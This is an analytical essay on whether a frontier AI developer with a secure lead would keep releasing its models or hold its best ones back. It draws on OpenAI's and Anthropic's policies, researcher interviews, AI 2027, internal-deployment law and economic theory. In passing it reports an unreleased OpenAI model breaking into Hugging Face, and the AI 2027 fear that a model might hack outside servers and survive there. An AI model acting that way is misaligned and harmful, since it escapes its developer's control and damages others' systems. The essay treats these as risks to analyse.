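Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dropping a safety pledge, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company had earlier committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

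The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains its changes as a response to a collective action problem, in which each developer's restraint does little good unless the others show it too. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen". The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

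Semafor's summary leaves out an appendix in which Anthropic kept a conditional form of the pledge. It covers highly capable models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and it can't yet match their protections. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which repeats the argument about collective action almost word for word.

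Anthropic has written down what it would do with a secure lead, which is unusually direct evidence of how a frontier developer might use one. Like OpenAI's clause, its promise suggests that a developer would release models later once rivals were far behind. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether it was ahead and whether the argument for safety was strong enough, and its promise is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do.

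### Pretext, sincere belief or two sufficient reasons

Much of this evidence fits three accounts of OpenAI's motives. The safety reasons might be a pretext, which the company would ignore if they cost it money. They might be sincere but too weak to have led to release without the profit motive. Or safety and profit might each be enough, so that OpenAI would release its models for either reason alone. All three accounts predict release when both reasons favor it, so cases where the reasons conflict are the ones that can help distinguish the accounts.

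| Account of the motive | Safety favors release, but release loses money | Release makes money, but safety is against it |
|---|---|---|
| The safety reasons are a pretext | OpenAI withholds the model | OpenAI releases it |
| They are sincere but too weak alone | OpenAI withholds the model | OpenAI may hold back if the cost is modest |
| Safety and profit are each enough | OpenAI releases the model | OpenAI may hold back even at a high cost |

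OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, scrapped a release and accepted the cost of monitoring, which counts against the crudest version of the pretext account, but commercial motives could explain part of this restraint. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman thought the shift toward safety worth its cost because it would maintain confidence in US companies, a reason a purely commercial company could also give. OpenAI may also have given up less by slowing down because it was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that OpenAI was considering a slowdown while it had too few chips to accept new subscribers to its $200 plan. Costly restraint before any public incident, while OpenAI had chips to spare, would be better evidence of sincerity.

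Other evidence suggests that OpenAI often puts commercial goals ahead of safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, left in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sources told Fortune that OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power and never delivered it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4.

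In September 2026, OpenAI came close to admitting that it couldn't slow down alone. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described its appeals. Days later, Altman said that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). If he meant it, OpenAI's concern was sincere but too weak to make it slow down alone. A cynic would reply that a company at or near the front has little to lose from a pause that binds everyone else.

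The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called iterative deployment "primarily a business case" for OpenAI, as for every other developer. He agreed that safety also favored it for now, but considered this "essentially a coincidence". He thought the doctrine could be great only if OpenAI used it partly to figure out when to stop.

The overlap between commercial and safety goals is probably more than a coincidence. A model that invents facts or deletes a customer's files is both a bad product and an unsafe one, so a company that fixes what its users complain about will also make some safety progress. The overlap is smaller for dangers that customers don't notice or wouldn't pay to avoid, such as a model that helps one user in a million build a weapon.

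The left-hand column would need a case in which OpenAI released a model at a loss because it thought the public needed to see it. Even such a case would be hard to interpret, since companies often lose money on a product at first to win customers. Internal records would help more, especially if they showed that someone had argued for a release on safety grounds, against the finance staff's advice, and won. Without such evidence, nobody can say whether OpenAI would still release its models if it stood to gain more by withholding them.

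### Why a commercial motive doesn't refute the argument

The doctrine could serve OpenAI's commercial interests and still be correct. Whether public use reveals problems that laboratories miss, and whether people adapt better to small steps, depends on facts about testing and institutions that would be the same if OpenAI were a charity.

A commercial motive reduces how much outsiders can learn from OpenAI's assurances. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is safe to release, and OpenAI always calls a safe model safe. If the company would also call an unsafe model safe 20 percent of the time, its assurance should raise that person's confidence to about 83 percent (0.5 divided by 0.6). If commercial pressure raises that rate to 90 percent, their confidence should rise only to about 53 percent (0.5 divided by 0.95). The model is the same in both cases, but the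 person needs evidence from someone with less to gain. This is why drug regulators ask for trials but don't reject a drug because its maker hopes to sell it.

Motive matters more for predicting what OpenAI will do. If the company has kept releasing models mainly because it is profitable, it may stop once keeping a model private is worth more than releasing it, even if the safety argument for release is sound.

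## Why a developer with a secure lead might keep its best models private

A developer gains more from keeping a model private than from releasing it once using the model internally is worth more than what customers would pay for access. The most likely such use is AI research. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company could one day go from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions by putting its own models to work, and that its income from selling access might then look small. Today, a developer that holds a model back risks losing ground to rivals, but a secure lead would remove that risk.

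### Chips for research or for customers

A developer has a limited number of chips, and the ones answering customers' questions can't run its experiments. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a former researcher at a leading AI company who thought that $100,000 of computing power might be worth $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries. That is a guess, and it holds only while the company has more good experiments than its chips can run.

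The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made a more technical argument about OpenAI's o1 and o3 in a January 2025 forum comment that Willison (2025) quoted. Both are early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Branwen thought much of the point of o1 was to produce training data for its successor. If o1 solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, the developer can cut the dead ends out of the successful attempt and train o3 on what remains. The new model then solves harder problems, and its solutions help train the next one.

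Chips that serve customers aren't producing this data, so Branwen was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1. He also doubted that customers supplied much training data, because OpenAI didn't train on business users' conversations unless they opted in.

Other readers suggested that release shows a developer where its model is weak and how people get around its safeguards, and that the attention draws investors. A large and varied public will try things that no hired expert tester would think of. Branwen's loop also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in math and code. It's less clear how a model could teach itself to summarize a book well, so a developer might need outside users for longer for tasks like that. OpenAI has kept releasing its reasoning models, but it has had close competitors the whole time.

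A secure lead would weaken the argument from scarce chips in one respect, because a developer years ahead has less need to hurry its research. But a company that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would probably hurry anyway.

### Research that widens the lead

A developer may be reluctant to sell a model that helps with AI research, because its competitors are among the customers who would gain most from it. Suppose the leader is one year of normal progress ahead and builds a model that triples the speed at which its researchers find better methods. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed forecast written as a story, assumes that about half of AI progress comes from better methods and the rest from additional computing power. On that assumption, the leader's overall pace doubles, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

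If a developer is one year ahead and its best model doubles its rate of progress, keeping the model private for a year would extend its lead to two years, because it would make two years of normal progress while its rivals made one. If it sold the model and its rivals used it equally well, they would also move at double speed. The lead would stay at one year of normal progress, but rivals could cover that distance in six months.

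Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, warned that companies may therefore grow reluctant to release such models, which would widen the gap between private and public AI. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) made the same argument and gave a small example, a coding assistant that Google trained on its proprietary data and reserved for its own engineers. OpenAI is trying to build much more capable research models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cited Altman's goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

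### Copying through public access

A rival can also learn from a stronger public model by distillation, which means sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. The rival never sees the original's weights and gets only part of its ability, but it avoids much of the research. Delaney and colleagues connected developers' reluctance to help competitors with Anthropic's efforts to detect distillation and its decision to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. A developer can close suspicious accounts, but the only sure way to prevent distillation is to let no outsider use the model.

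Keeping a model private doesn't stop someone from stealing its weights. Delaney and colleagues thought a model in internal use would probably be no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder, but it would be more valuable to a thief. AI Frontiers argued that a country trying to reach the front of the field would have to steal the newest internal models, because by the time a model went on sale, its developer would already have newer ones.

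### Blame, lawsuits and politics

If someone uses a public model to attack a hospital, the victims and legislators can hold its developer responsible, but if a developer withholds a model that would have sped up the search for a drug, no particular patient can complain. A company that cares about its own position will therefore be more cautious about release than the balance of harms and benefits warrants. People on AI forums have suggested that developers may reach a point where a model is so useful for hacking, and its safeguards so easy to bypass, that the lawsuits and political pressure would cost more than the model could earn.

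A developer might keep a model private because it considers the model dangerous. Anthropic gave this reason in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners. A developer might also fear that an AI disaster could lead to regulation that holds back the whole industry. AI Frontiers compared such a disaster to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, after which regulation became so strict that construction of new American plants stalled until 2013.

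A developer with a secure lead would find it harder to defend releasing a model, because it couldn't tell a court or a congressional committee that a competitor would have sold the same thing a month later. But private models can also cause public trouble, as OpenAI found when one of them broke into Hugging Face.

### Selling a weaker version

A developer that kept its best model private could still earn income by selling a weaker one. A PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to train a large model and keep it private, because selling it would be uneconomical and would let others distill it. The student expected the companies to then distill it themselves into cheaper models for the public. Branwen had made a similar prediction. Many customers might not mind, since most everyday tasks don't need the best model.

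The further ahead a developer is, the weaker its public model can be. A developer whose rivals are two months behind can't sell anything much older than its latest model. With a two-year lead, it could sell a model eighteen months behind its own best and still have the best product on the market. The pursuit of revenue now pushes companies to release their strongest models, but a developer with that lead could use revenue from an older model to pay for keeping its best work private.

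A developer with patient enough investors might not need customers at all. Safe Superintelligence was founded to build superintelligence directly and has said that it will have no other product. Stix and colleagues inferred that the company would very likely keep any earlier systems to itself, possibly including ones that people would call AGI.

### What AI researchers expect

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty clearly addressed whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that companies would differ.

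The figure in the paper's abstract is higher, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The abstract's looser wording may account for the difference.

| Reason to keep the models private | Transcripts | Reason to release them | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a competitive advantage | 12 | Pressure to earn revenue and satisfy investors | 10 |
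| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Keeping capabilities from spreading | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Valuable uses in fields the company doesn't know | 4 |
| | | Secrets leak, or others discover them independently | 3 |

Many participants saw reasons on both sides. A startup founder thought people overestimated how likely labs were to keep their models secret, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. A researcher at a leading company thought AI developers knew so little about other industries that they would gain far more by trading with those industries than by trying to automate everything alone. Neither argument requires a close competitor, although the founder also said labs want to beat each other.

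These results are suggestive at best. Even in a random sample of AI researchers, a result of 10 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. The interviewers instead found seven participants through papers on subjects like AI that improves itself, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations, so people who already took the idea seriously were probably overrepresented. Claude sorted the transcripts into positions, and one author working alone identified the recurring reasons, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have agreed. The participants were also mostly predicting what companies with competitors would do, as the most common reason for secrecy shows.

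### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, the critic of OpenAI's 2023 plan, helped write *AI 2027*. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and uses each model to speed up work on the next.

AI 2027 describes a fictional developer, OpenBrain, that releases Agent-1 in early 2026, after several public models have matched its previous one. Late that year, just as others seem to be catching up, it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1. In January 2027 it decides not to release Agent-2. It cites the risk that the model might be able to hack into outside servers and survive there, but it also wants to focus on its own research. It also keeps Agent-3, which writes code better than any human, in-house. In July, American competitors approach the level OpenBrain had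 reached in January, and it responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper, less capable version. By September its staff are working with Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human.

Most politicians, academics and journalists in the story underestimate how fast AI is advancing, partly because few people outside OpenBrain have used its newest models. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the British government learns nothing about the models the company keeps private.

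In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases a model only after a competitor gets close, so it might have released nothing without rivals. The story is invented, however, and this pattern is evidence only of what some well-informed people found plausible. AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it was presented as one of many possible futures. In July 2025, three months after publication, its median forecast for a superhuman coder was pushed back by a year and a half. OpenBrain's lead would also be too short to count as secure on most plans, and much of its secrecy is a response to the race with China.

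### Arguments about developing in secret

A developer could also hide a private model's existence, so that the public couldn't even prepare for it. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guessed that new capabilities typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of them, and predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to keep it secret for longer. He thought they would fear that disclosure could cause a public backlash, spur competitors to race harder, and help opponents get the project shut down. He compared them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

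Kokotajlo opposed such secrecy because it would leave a few dozen people to judge whether an extremely powerful system was trustworthy, and would give them unprecedented power if it was. He had once worried that openness would make rivals race harder, but later concluded that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He also concluded that China's government would find out through spying, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project even while it was kept secret from Congress.

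He proposed that developers publish test scores for their best internal models and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally. That would be unusually broad for limited access.

One commenter objected that so much openness would show other American companies which lines of research worked, help them raise money and let them distill the models. Another replied that it mattered whether companies would spend more on safety if their competitors were further behind. If they wouldn't, protecting the leader's secrets would do little for safety.

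A company might find such a secret hard to keep, because data centers are visible from space, employees talk, and investors want to see customers. People who think secrecy is feasible respond that if research is mostly automated, few humans need to know the whole story. They argue that the company can monitor its AI workers completely, erase their memories, and fund itself by selling older models. An employee who spoke out might not be believed, because the public has already heard so many exaggerated claims about AI.

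### Why the law might not prevent it

The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union cover some of the risks of a private model, but they don't require its developer to offer it to anyone. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company can keep a model exclusively for its own use for the model's whole lifetime.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, address internal use most directly. Both require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send regulators confidential summaries, normally every three months. Companies must follow the precautions they describe, but as Delaney and colleagues noted, neither law sets a minimum standard for them.

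Kwon and Casper found other gaps. Both laws expect a developer to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. A company may adjust an internal model every day, and it decides which changes are big enough to report. Regulators hear about public products from users, journalists and competitors, but for private models they depend on the company's own summaries, which don't have to include the underlying test data. Charnock and colleagues added that outsiders may find it especially hard to judge what the best unreleased models can do, and therefore how much damage a thief could do with one.

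Kwon and Casper thought that the EU's AI Act would cover most working uses of a general-purpose model inside a company. But the accompanying code of practice calls for detailed reports on a model when the developer places it on the market. For a purely internal model, officials would mainly see a general account of the company's safety procedures. A bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025 would let officials demand a developer's code and weights, but its ban on deployment without compliance would apply only once a model left the developer's custody.

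Regulators and courts might close some of these gaps by interpreting the laws broadly. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. For now, though, the laws give a developer a small extra reason to keep a model private, because California and New York require a public transparency report when a developer offers a new frontier model to outsiders but not when it uses the model only internally.

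A government could also act without a new law. One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that if a laboratory kept such a model to itself, "the FBI would raid them". A raid might end the company's exclusive control without giving the public access. Officials might leave the model unreleased so that they could use it themselves or keep it from foreign governments.

### Reasons for secrecy that depend on rivals

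Several of these reasons apply only if the developer has rivals or could have them later. One is protecting a competitive advantage, the most common reason in the interviews. Another is preventing distillation, which is a threat only if somebody else has the chips and staff to train a copy.

The security of a developer's lead may depend on what it releases. Suppose a developer is two years ahead of its rivals and wants to stay ahead for the next eighteen months. If rivals could gain a year by distilling its best model and using it in their own research, the lead is secure only until the model goes on sale. Following OpenAI's doctrine would then create competitive pressure that the developer doesn't currently face.

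The temptation to withhold models therefore doesn't necessarily grow with the lead. A company whose rivals are weeks behind has to release models to keep its customers. A company with a long lead that it could still lose has the most to gain from secrecy. If nobody could catch up no matter what it released, it wouldn't need secrecy to protect its lead, and its main remaining reasons to withhold models would be a shortage of chips and fear of blame. It could partly address both by charging high prices and choosing its customers carefully.

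## Why a developer with a secure lead might go on releasing

A developer with a secure lead would still have to pay for chips, data centers and staff. A few companies, such as Safe Superintelligence, rely entirely on investors' money, but most large developers sell access to their models to help cover these costs. They would need that income even without rivals, which is the best reason to expect a lone leader to keep releasing models.

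### Income from wide use

OpenAI describes revenue, wide use and research as parts of one system. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, Friar (2026) wrote that better models open up new work, cheaper computing makes the work affordable, and revenue "from growing adoption funds further research and infrastructure". By September 2026, OpenAI's products had more than a billion weekly users and reached 2.5 million businesses. Advertising supports free access, which lets people find out what AI can do for them. Subscriptions and usage charges let them spend more as they find more value in it.

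None of this requires a competitor. Friar also wrote that OpenAI judges each investment partly by the demand it can serve, so it would struggle to justify much of what it has built if it stopped serving customers.

The cycle shows that OpenAI needs customers, but not that it must sell them its newest model. Friar cited a study of people on individual ChatGPT plans, whose daily message volume was about 50 percent higher six months after signup than in the first month. New models may account for part of that growth, but if habit accounts for most of it, OpenAI could earn more from its existing customers for a while without releasing anything better. In OpenAI's plan for 2026, *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo wrote that models could already do far more than most people used them for. A company with close rivals has to improve its products and its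 models at the same time, but a lone leader could spend a year or two on the products.

An older economic argument gives a developer more reason to sell. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated an invention as information, which a buyer can reproduce at little cost. Without legal protection, the owner can keep an effective monopoly only by being the sole user of the information, but Arrow noted that the owner "may not be able to exploit it as effectively as others". This supports the researcher who told Field and colleagues that AI developers would gain more by trading with other industries than by automating everything alone.

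An online service partly solves Arrow's problem, because customers can use a model without receiving its weights. Arrow also thought that any productive use of information would reveal some of it, as happens with distillation.

### Pressure from investors, governments and staff

Investors would still want a return, but a secure lead might make them more patient. Today they have reason to fear that a company will lose its customers for good if it stops selling. If customers had no rival to switch to, investors might accept two years of research in private, provided they believed it would produce something worth more than two years of sales.

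Customers would lose much of their influence. A business that dislikes OpenAI's prices or models can currently move to Anthropic or Google. If there were only one leader, the business could complain or spend less, but it couldn't get a comparable model elsewhere. The leader's main reason to serve customers well would be to persuade them to buy more.

Governments would have more power over a lone leader than customers would. Governments could offer it large contracts for its best model, or threaten to break up or take over the company if it kept that model to itself. They might also ask it to slow a release. Government pressure is therefore more likely to get access for officials than for the public.

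A developer's staff could threaten to leave if it stopped releasing. Arrow noted that people who move between companies spread information, and that the law can only partly prevent this. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so a leading developer would have to take the threat seriously. The threat would matter less as AI took over more of the research. Friar reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labor.

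OpenAI has also made promises that employees and journalists could hold it to. In its 2018 Charter, it committed to using any influence over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". Altman wrote in 2026 that the goal was to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". These promises would make permanent secrecy embarrassing, but neither sets a deadline for giving the public access.

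### Whether a lead would make releases more careful

Many people who worry about the AI race think that a developer without rivals would release its models later and test them better. OpenAI's Charter gives this view some support. In it, OpenAI said it feared that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

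If OpenAI kept this promise, the other project would have one fewer competitor and OpenAI's help, so its lead would become more secure. The promise makes sense only if OpenAI thought that one careful developer with a lead was safer than two careful developers racing each other. But it covers only what OpenAI would do if it were behind. The Charter contains no guidance on how quickly a leader should release its models, and OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project was close enough and careful enough to deserve its help.

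OpenAI's newer principles, from April 2026, leave out the promise, though Euronews (2026) found that they share the Charter's aim of benefiting all of humanity. The closest they come to the promise is Altman's expectation of sometimes working with governments and competitors before going further. This is not a commitment, and it depends on other developers agreeing. OpenAI has kept the Charter on its website, so the status of the promise is unclear.

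The argument for caution doesn't depend on the Charter, however. A developer loses less by delaying when no rival can take its customers. OpenAI said its pause in September 2026 hurt its competitive position, which wouldn't happen to a developer with no close rivals. Anthropic's promise to delay dangerous models if it has a significant lead relies on the same reasoning.

Economists who study patent races, in which companies compete to make the same discovery, have found that a leader may slow down. Gilbert's (2006) survey of this research, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, compares the leader to a boat in a sailing race, which "does not have to put on additional sail" as long as nobody can pass it. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes models in which luck plays no part, and even a tiny advantage lets the leader act like a monopolist and still beat its rival. When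 luck matters, a follower can catch up, and Gilbert found that the leader often keeps investing at least as much as before. A developer would therefore have to be very sure of its lead before it slowed down.

Testing more carefully can also make releases less gradual. If a lone leader tested each release for a year while its research continued at full speed, the steps between releases would grow unless the developer also released the intermediate models or slowed its research. Having no rivals would let it do either, but the safety argument for testing longer gives it no particular reason to.

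### Competing with its own older models

Arrow concluded that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a company in a competitive industry does. Suppose a monopolist's current model earns 4 a year, and a new one would earn 9 but make the old one worthless. The monopolist gains 5 by introducing it. A newcomer with the same invention would gain all 9, because it has no earlier sales to lose. The economist Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect, as Gilbert recounts.

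Arrow compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. If the invention lowers the cost of making one unit of a product from *c* to *c′* and raises the monopolist's profit from *P* to *P′*, it is worth *P′* − *P* to the monopolist. The inventor can collect the full *P′* if costs fall far enough for the old method to drop out of use. If they fall less, companies will pay at most the saving of *c* − *c′* per unit, but Arrow proved that the inventor still gains more than the monopolist would.

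The monopolist's disadvantage is largest in absolute terms for big inventions, where it equals *P*, but largest in proportion for small ones. Gradual release depends on small improvements, which a monopolist therefore has relatively little reason to pursue. If each launch also has a fixed cost, a lone leader would probably prefer a few large releases to many small ones.

Arrow's result concerns the decision to invent, though, so it is weaker evidence about the decision to release. A developer that has built a model for its own research has already paid for the invention. In the example, the monopolist still gains 5 by launching the new model. The replacement effect reduces that gain, but only other costs can turn it into a loss.

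Arrow also meant something stricter by monopoly than a temporary lead. In his model, only the monopolist can invent, and he considered a monopoly closer to competition if newcomers could end it with their own inventions. His result therefore applies to a developer only while its lead is secure.

A monopolist may even gain more than a newcomer if it can sell the old product alongside the new one. Suppose ten businesses would each pay 10 for the new model or 3 for the old one, and ten casual users would each pay 3 for the new model or 2 for the old one.

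| What the monopolist sells | Best prices | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Old model only | 2 | 20 × 2 = 40 |
| New model only | 10 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Both models | 9 for the new, 2 for the old | 10 × 9 + 10 × 2 = 110 |

The monopolist has to lower the new model's price to 9 so that the businesses don't switch to the cheap one, but it still earns more by selling both. Gilbert describes 1998 work by Greenstein and Ramey showing that this ability to separate customers can give a monopolist more reason than a new competitor has to launch a better product. *Product Innovation Incentives* reaches a similar result by comparing a monopolist that sells both products with two companies that sell one each. In its model, the monopolist has the greater incentive if and only if the new product is of higher quality.

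New AI models are usually better than the ones they replace, and developers already sell several grades at different prices. This is probably the best commercial argument for a lone leader to offer its newest model to at least some customers.

### Pre-empting a challenger

A monopolist might also innovate to keep others out. In Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's 1982 model, a monopolist and a challenger bid for the patent on a new technology. Suppose the monopolist earns 10 if it wins. If the challenger wins, the two companies compete, and the monopolist earns 4 and the challenger 3. The challenger will bid no more than 3, but the monopolist will bid up to 6 to avoid falling from 10 to 4. The monopolist can always outbid the challenger when competition would reduce the total profit in the market, here from 10 to 7. If the new technology were good enough to make the old one irrelevant, the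 challenger could earn the full monopoly profit and would bid as much as the monopolist.

A monopolist has a reason to own the next technology, but it doesn't have to sell that technology. Norbäck, Olofsson and Persson (2020) note that Gilbert and Newbery showed a company may want to develop a patent to keep others out and then never use it. An AI developer could similarly deter rivals with a finished model it hadn't released. Investors would be reluctant to spend billions on a challenger if the leader could release a better model as soon as the challenger launched.

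The comparison with patents is loose, because no patent stops a rival from training a model with the same abilities. Economists also disputed the result. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that it depends on the assumption that nobody can sell the patent afterward. If the winner can sell it, a challenger that is better at research always wins the race. Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replaced the auction with research that might fail. Gilbert explains that the monopolist then invests less than the challenger if the new technology would make the old one obsolete. As long as the challenger is unlikely to succeed, the monopolist expects to keep its old profit anyway, so innovating would gain it only the increase.

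A developer with a secure lead is in roughly that position. It has no rival to pre-empt soon, so pre-emption gives it little reason to hurry out a new model. If it began to fear a challenger, it might rush out a model, but its lead would then no longer be secure.

### Selling a model and renting it out

Even a monopolist can face competition from its own future sales. *Durability and Monopoly* (Coase, 1972) asks what price a supplier would charge if it owned the entire stock of a good that never wears out, such as all the land in the United States.

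Suppose five buyers each want one plot and would pay at most 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and selling costs nothing. The owner would earn the most by setting a single price of 6 and selling three plots for a total of 18. But once those buyers have paid, the owner can earn another 6 by selling one plot at 4 and then one at 2. If the buyers expect this and the owner can change prices quickly, they lose almost nothing by waiting, so even the keenest buyer won't pay much more than 2. With many more buyers, some of whom value land at barely more than it costs to supply, the price is close to cost from the start.

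If an AI developer sold permanent copies of its models, Coase's problem would give it a strong reason to keep releasing new ones, even if it had no rivals. Anyone who had bought a copy could use it forever, so to earn more, the developer would have to find new buyers at lower prices or build a model good enough that its old customers would pay again.

Most leading developers avoid this by renting out their models. The Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023) explains that Coase himself suggested leasing the good or making it less durable. A ChatGPT subscriber pays again every month, whether or not the model has improved. If OpenAI cut the price, it would lose income from all its existing subscribers, so customers have less reason to expect a cut and wait for it.

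Charging for each use takes the business even further from Coase's example. EconPort's *Durable Goods Monopoly* contrasts durable goods with flow goods, such as food, which people use up and buy again. An answer from a model is often more like food than land, but a company that pays for a model to write its accounting software can keep the software for years.

Subscriptions and metered use therefore remove one reason a lone leader might have had to keep releasing models. Another remains, since a better model can make more work worth paying for. But Friar also pointed out that better models may finish a task in fewer attempts, which would reduce what the developer earns per task if it charges by use. Under metered pricing, the developer earns more from a new model only if the extra work outweighs the attempts saved.

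Coase's conclusion can also fail when a seller needs costly equipment to supply customers. McAfee and Wiseman (2008), in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, assumed that the capacity to sell faster costs something, however little. The seller then has a reason to keep capacity low and sell slowly, so the price starts high and falls gradually. The two proved that the seller can earn at least 29.8 percent of an ordinary monopolist's profit, whereas Coase's reasoning would leave it with almost nothing.

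Chips are expensive, and a lone leader that was short of them might offer a new model first to the customers who would pay the most, then lower the price as it added more chips. This would look a lot like a staged release, but ability to pay would determine who got access first, and the pauses between stages wouldn't necessarily give anyone time to look for harm.

### An illustrative sum

A simple calculation can combine these incentives. Suppose a developer has finished a new model and estimates what it would gain or lose over the next year by releasing it. The numbers are invented, so only the comparison between the columns is meaningful.

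| Effect of releasing the model | With rivals | Without rivals, low added revenue | Without rivals, high added revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added revenue | +10 | +4 | +8 |
| Sales saved from rivals | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning from users | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Computing power taken from research | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Copying by rivals | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Liability | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| **Total** | **+6** | **−3** | **+1** |

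With rivals, the developer gains 6 by releasing. Without them, releasing no longer saves sales worth 8 or loses 5 to copying. If added revenue stayed at 10, the developer would still gain 3. Added revenue would probably be lower, because most potential buyers of the new model would already be paying for the old one. If it fell to 4, the developer would lose 3 by releasing, and if it fell only to 8, the developer would gain 1.

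In the columns without rivals, learning and liability add up to −1, so the developer gains by releasing only if added revenue exceeds the research value of the computing power by more than 1. If that research value is 6, added revenue must exceed 7.

The value of the research lost to serving customers could fall or rise. Friar reported that one of OpenAI's own models had helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20 percent. If the lost research fell by the same proportion, from 6 to 4.8, the developer would need only 5.8 in added revenue to break even. But if AI agents made each chip twice as valuable for research, the loss would rise from 6 to 12, and even the higher revenue would leave the developer 5 short. A model that is more useful for research therefore has to earn more from customers to be worth releasing.

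The 5 for copying drops out of the sum only if rivals couldn't use what they copied to threaten the lead. If they could, the developer would lose 4 by releasing, even with added revenue of 8.

By the same figures, a secure lead could make caution much cheaper. Suppose three more months of testing would halve the expected liability from 3 to 1.5. In the last column, the delay would cost a quarter of the year's revenue and learning but free the chips for research, for a net cost of (8 + 2 − 6)/4 = 1. The developer would therefore gain 0.5 by waiting. If it had rivals, it could also lose much of the 8 in sales to them during those three months, and the delay would then cost more than it saved.

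### Releasing something or releasing the best model

Even if releasing its best model would gain the developer 1, it might do better by releasing a weaker one. Suppose a smaller version would bring in revenue of 5 and learning worth 1, while taking computing power worth 2 from research and creating liability of 1. The gain would be 3. If the developer had to choose, it would sell the smaller version and keep the best one for its researchers. The best model would be the better choice only if it brought in more than 10, the amount it added when there were rivals.

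The same is true of most of the pressures that would remain without rivals, since an older or weaker model can satisfy most customers and investors. A developer can also win prestige with a private model by publishing its results. Friar announced that one of OpenAI's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and OpenAI could take credit for the solution without giving anyone else access to the model.

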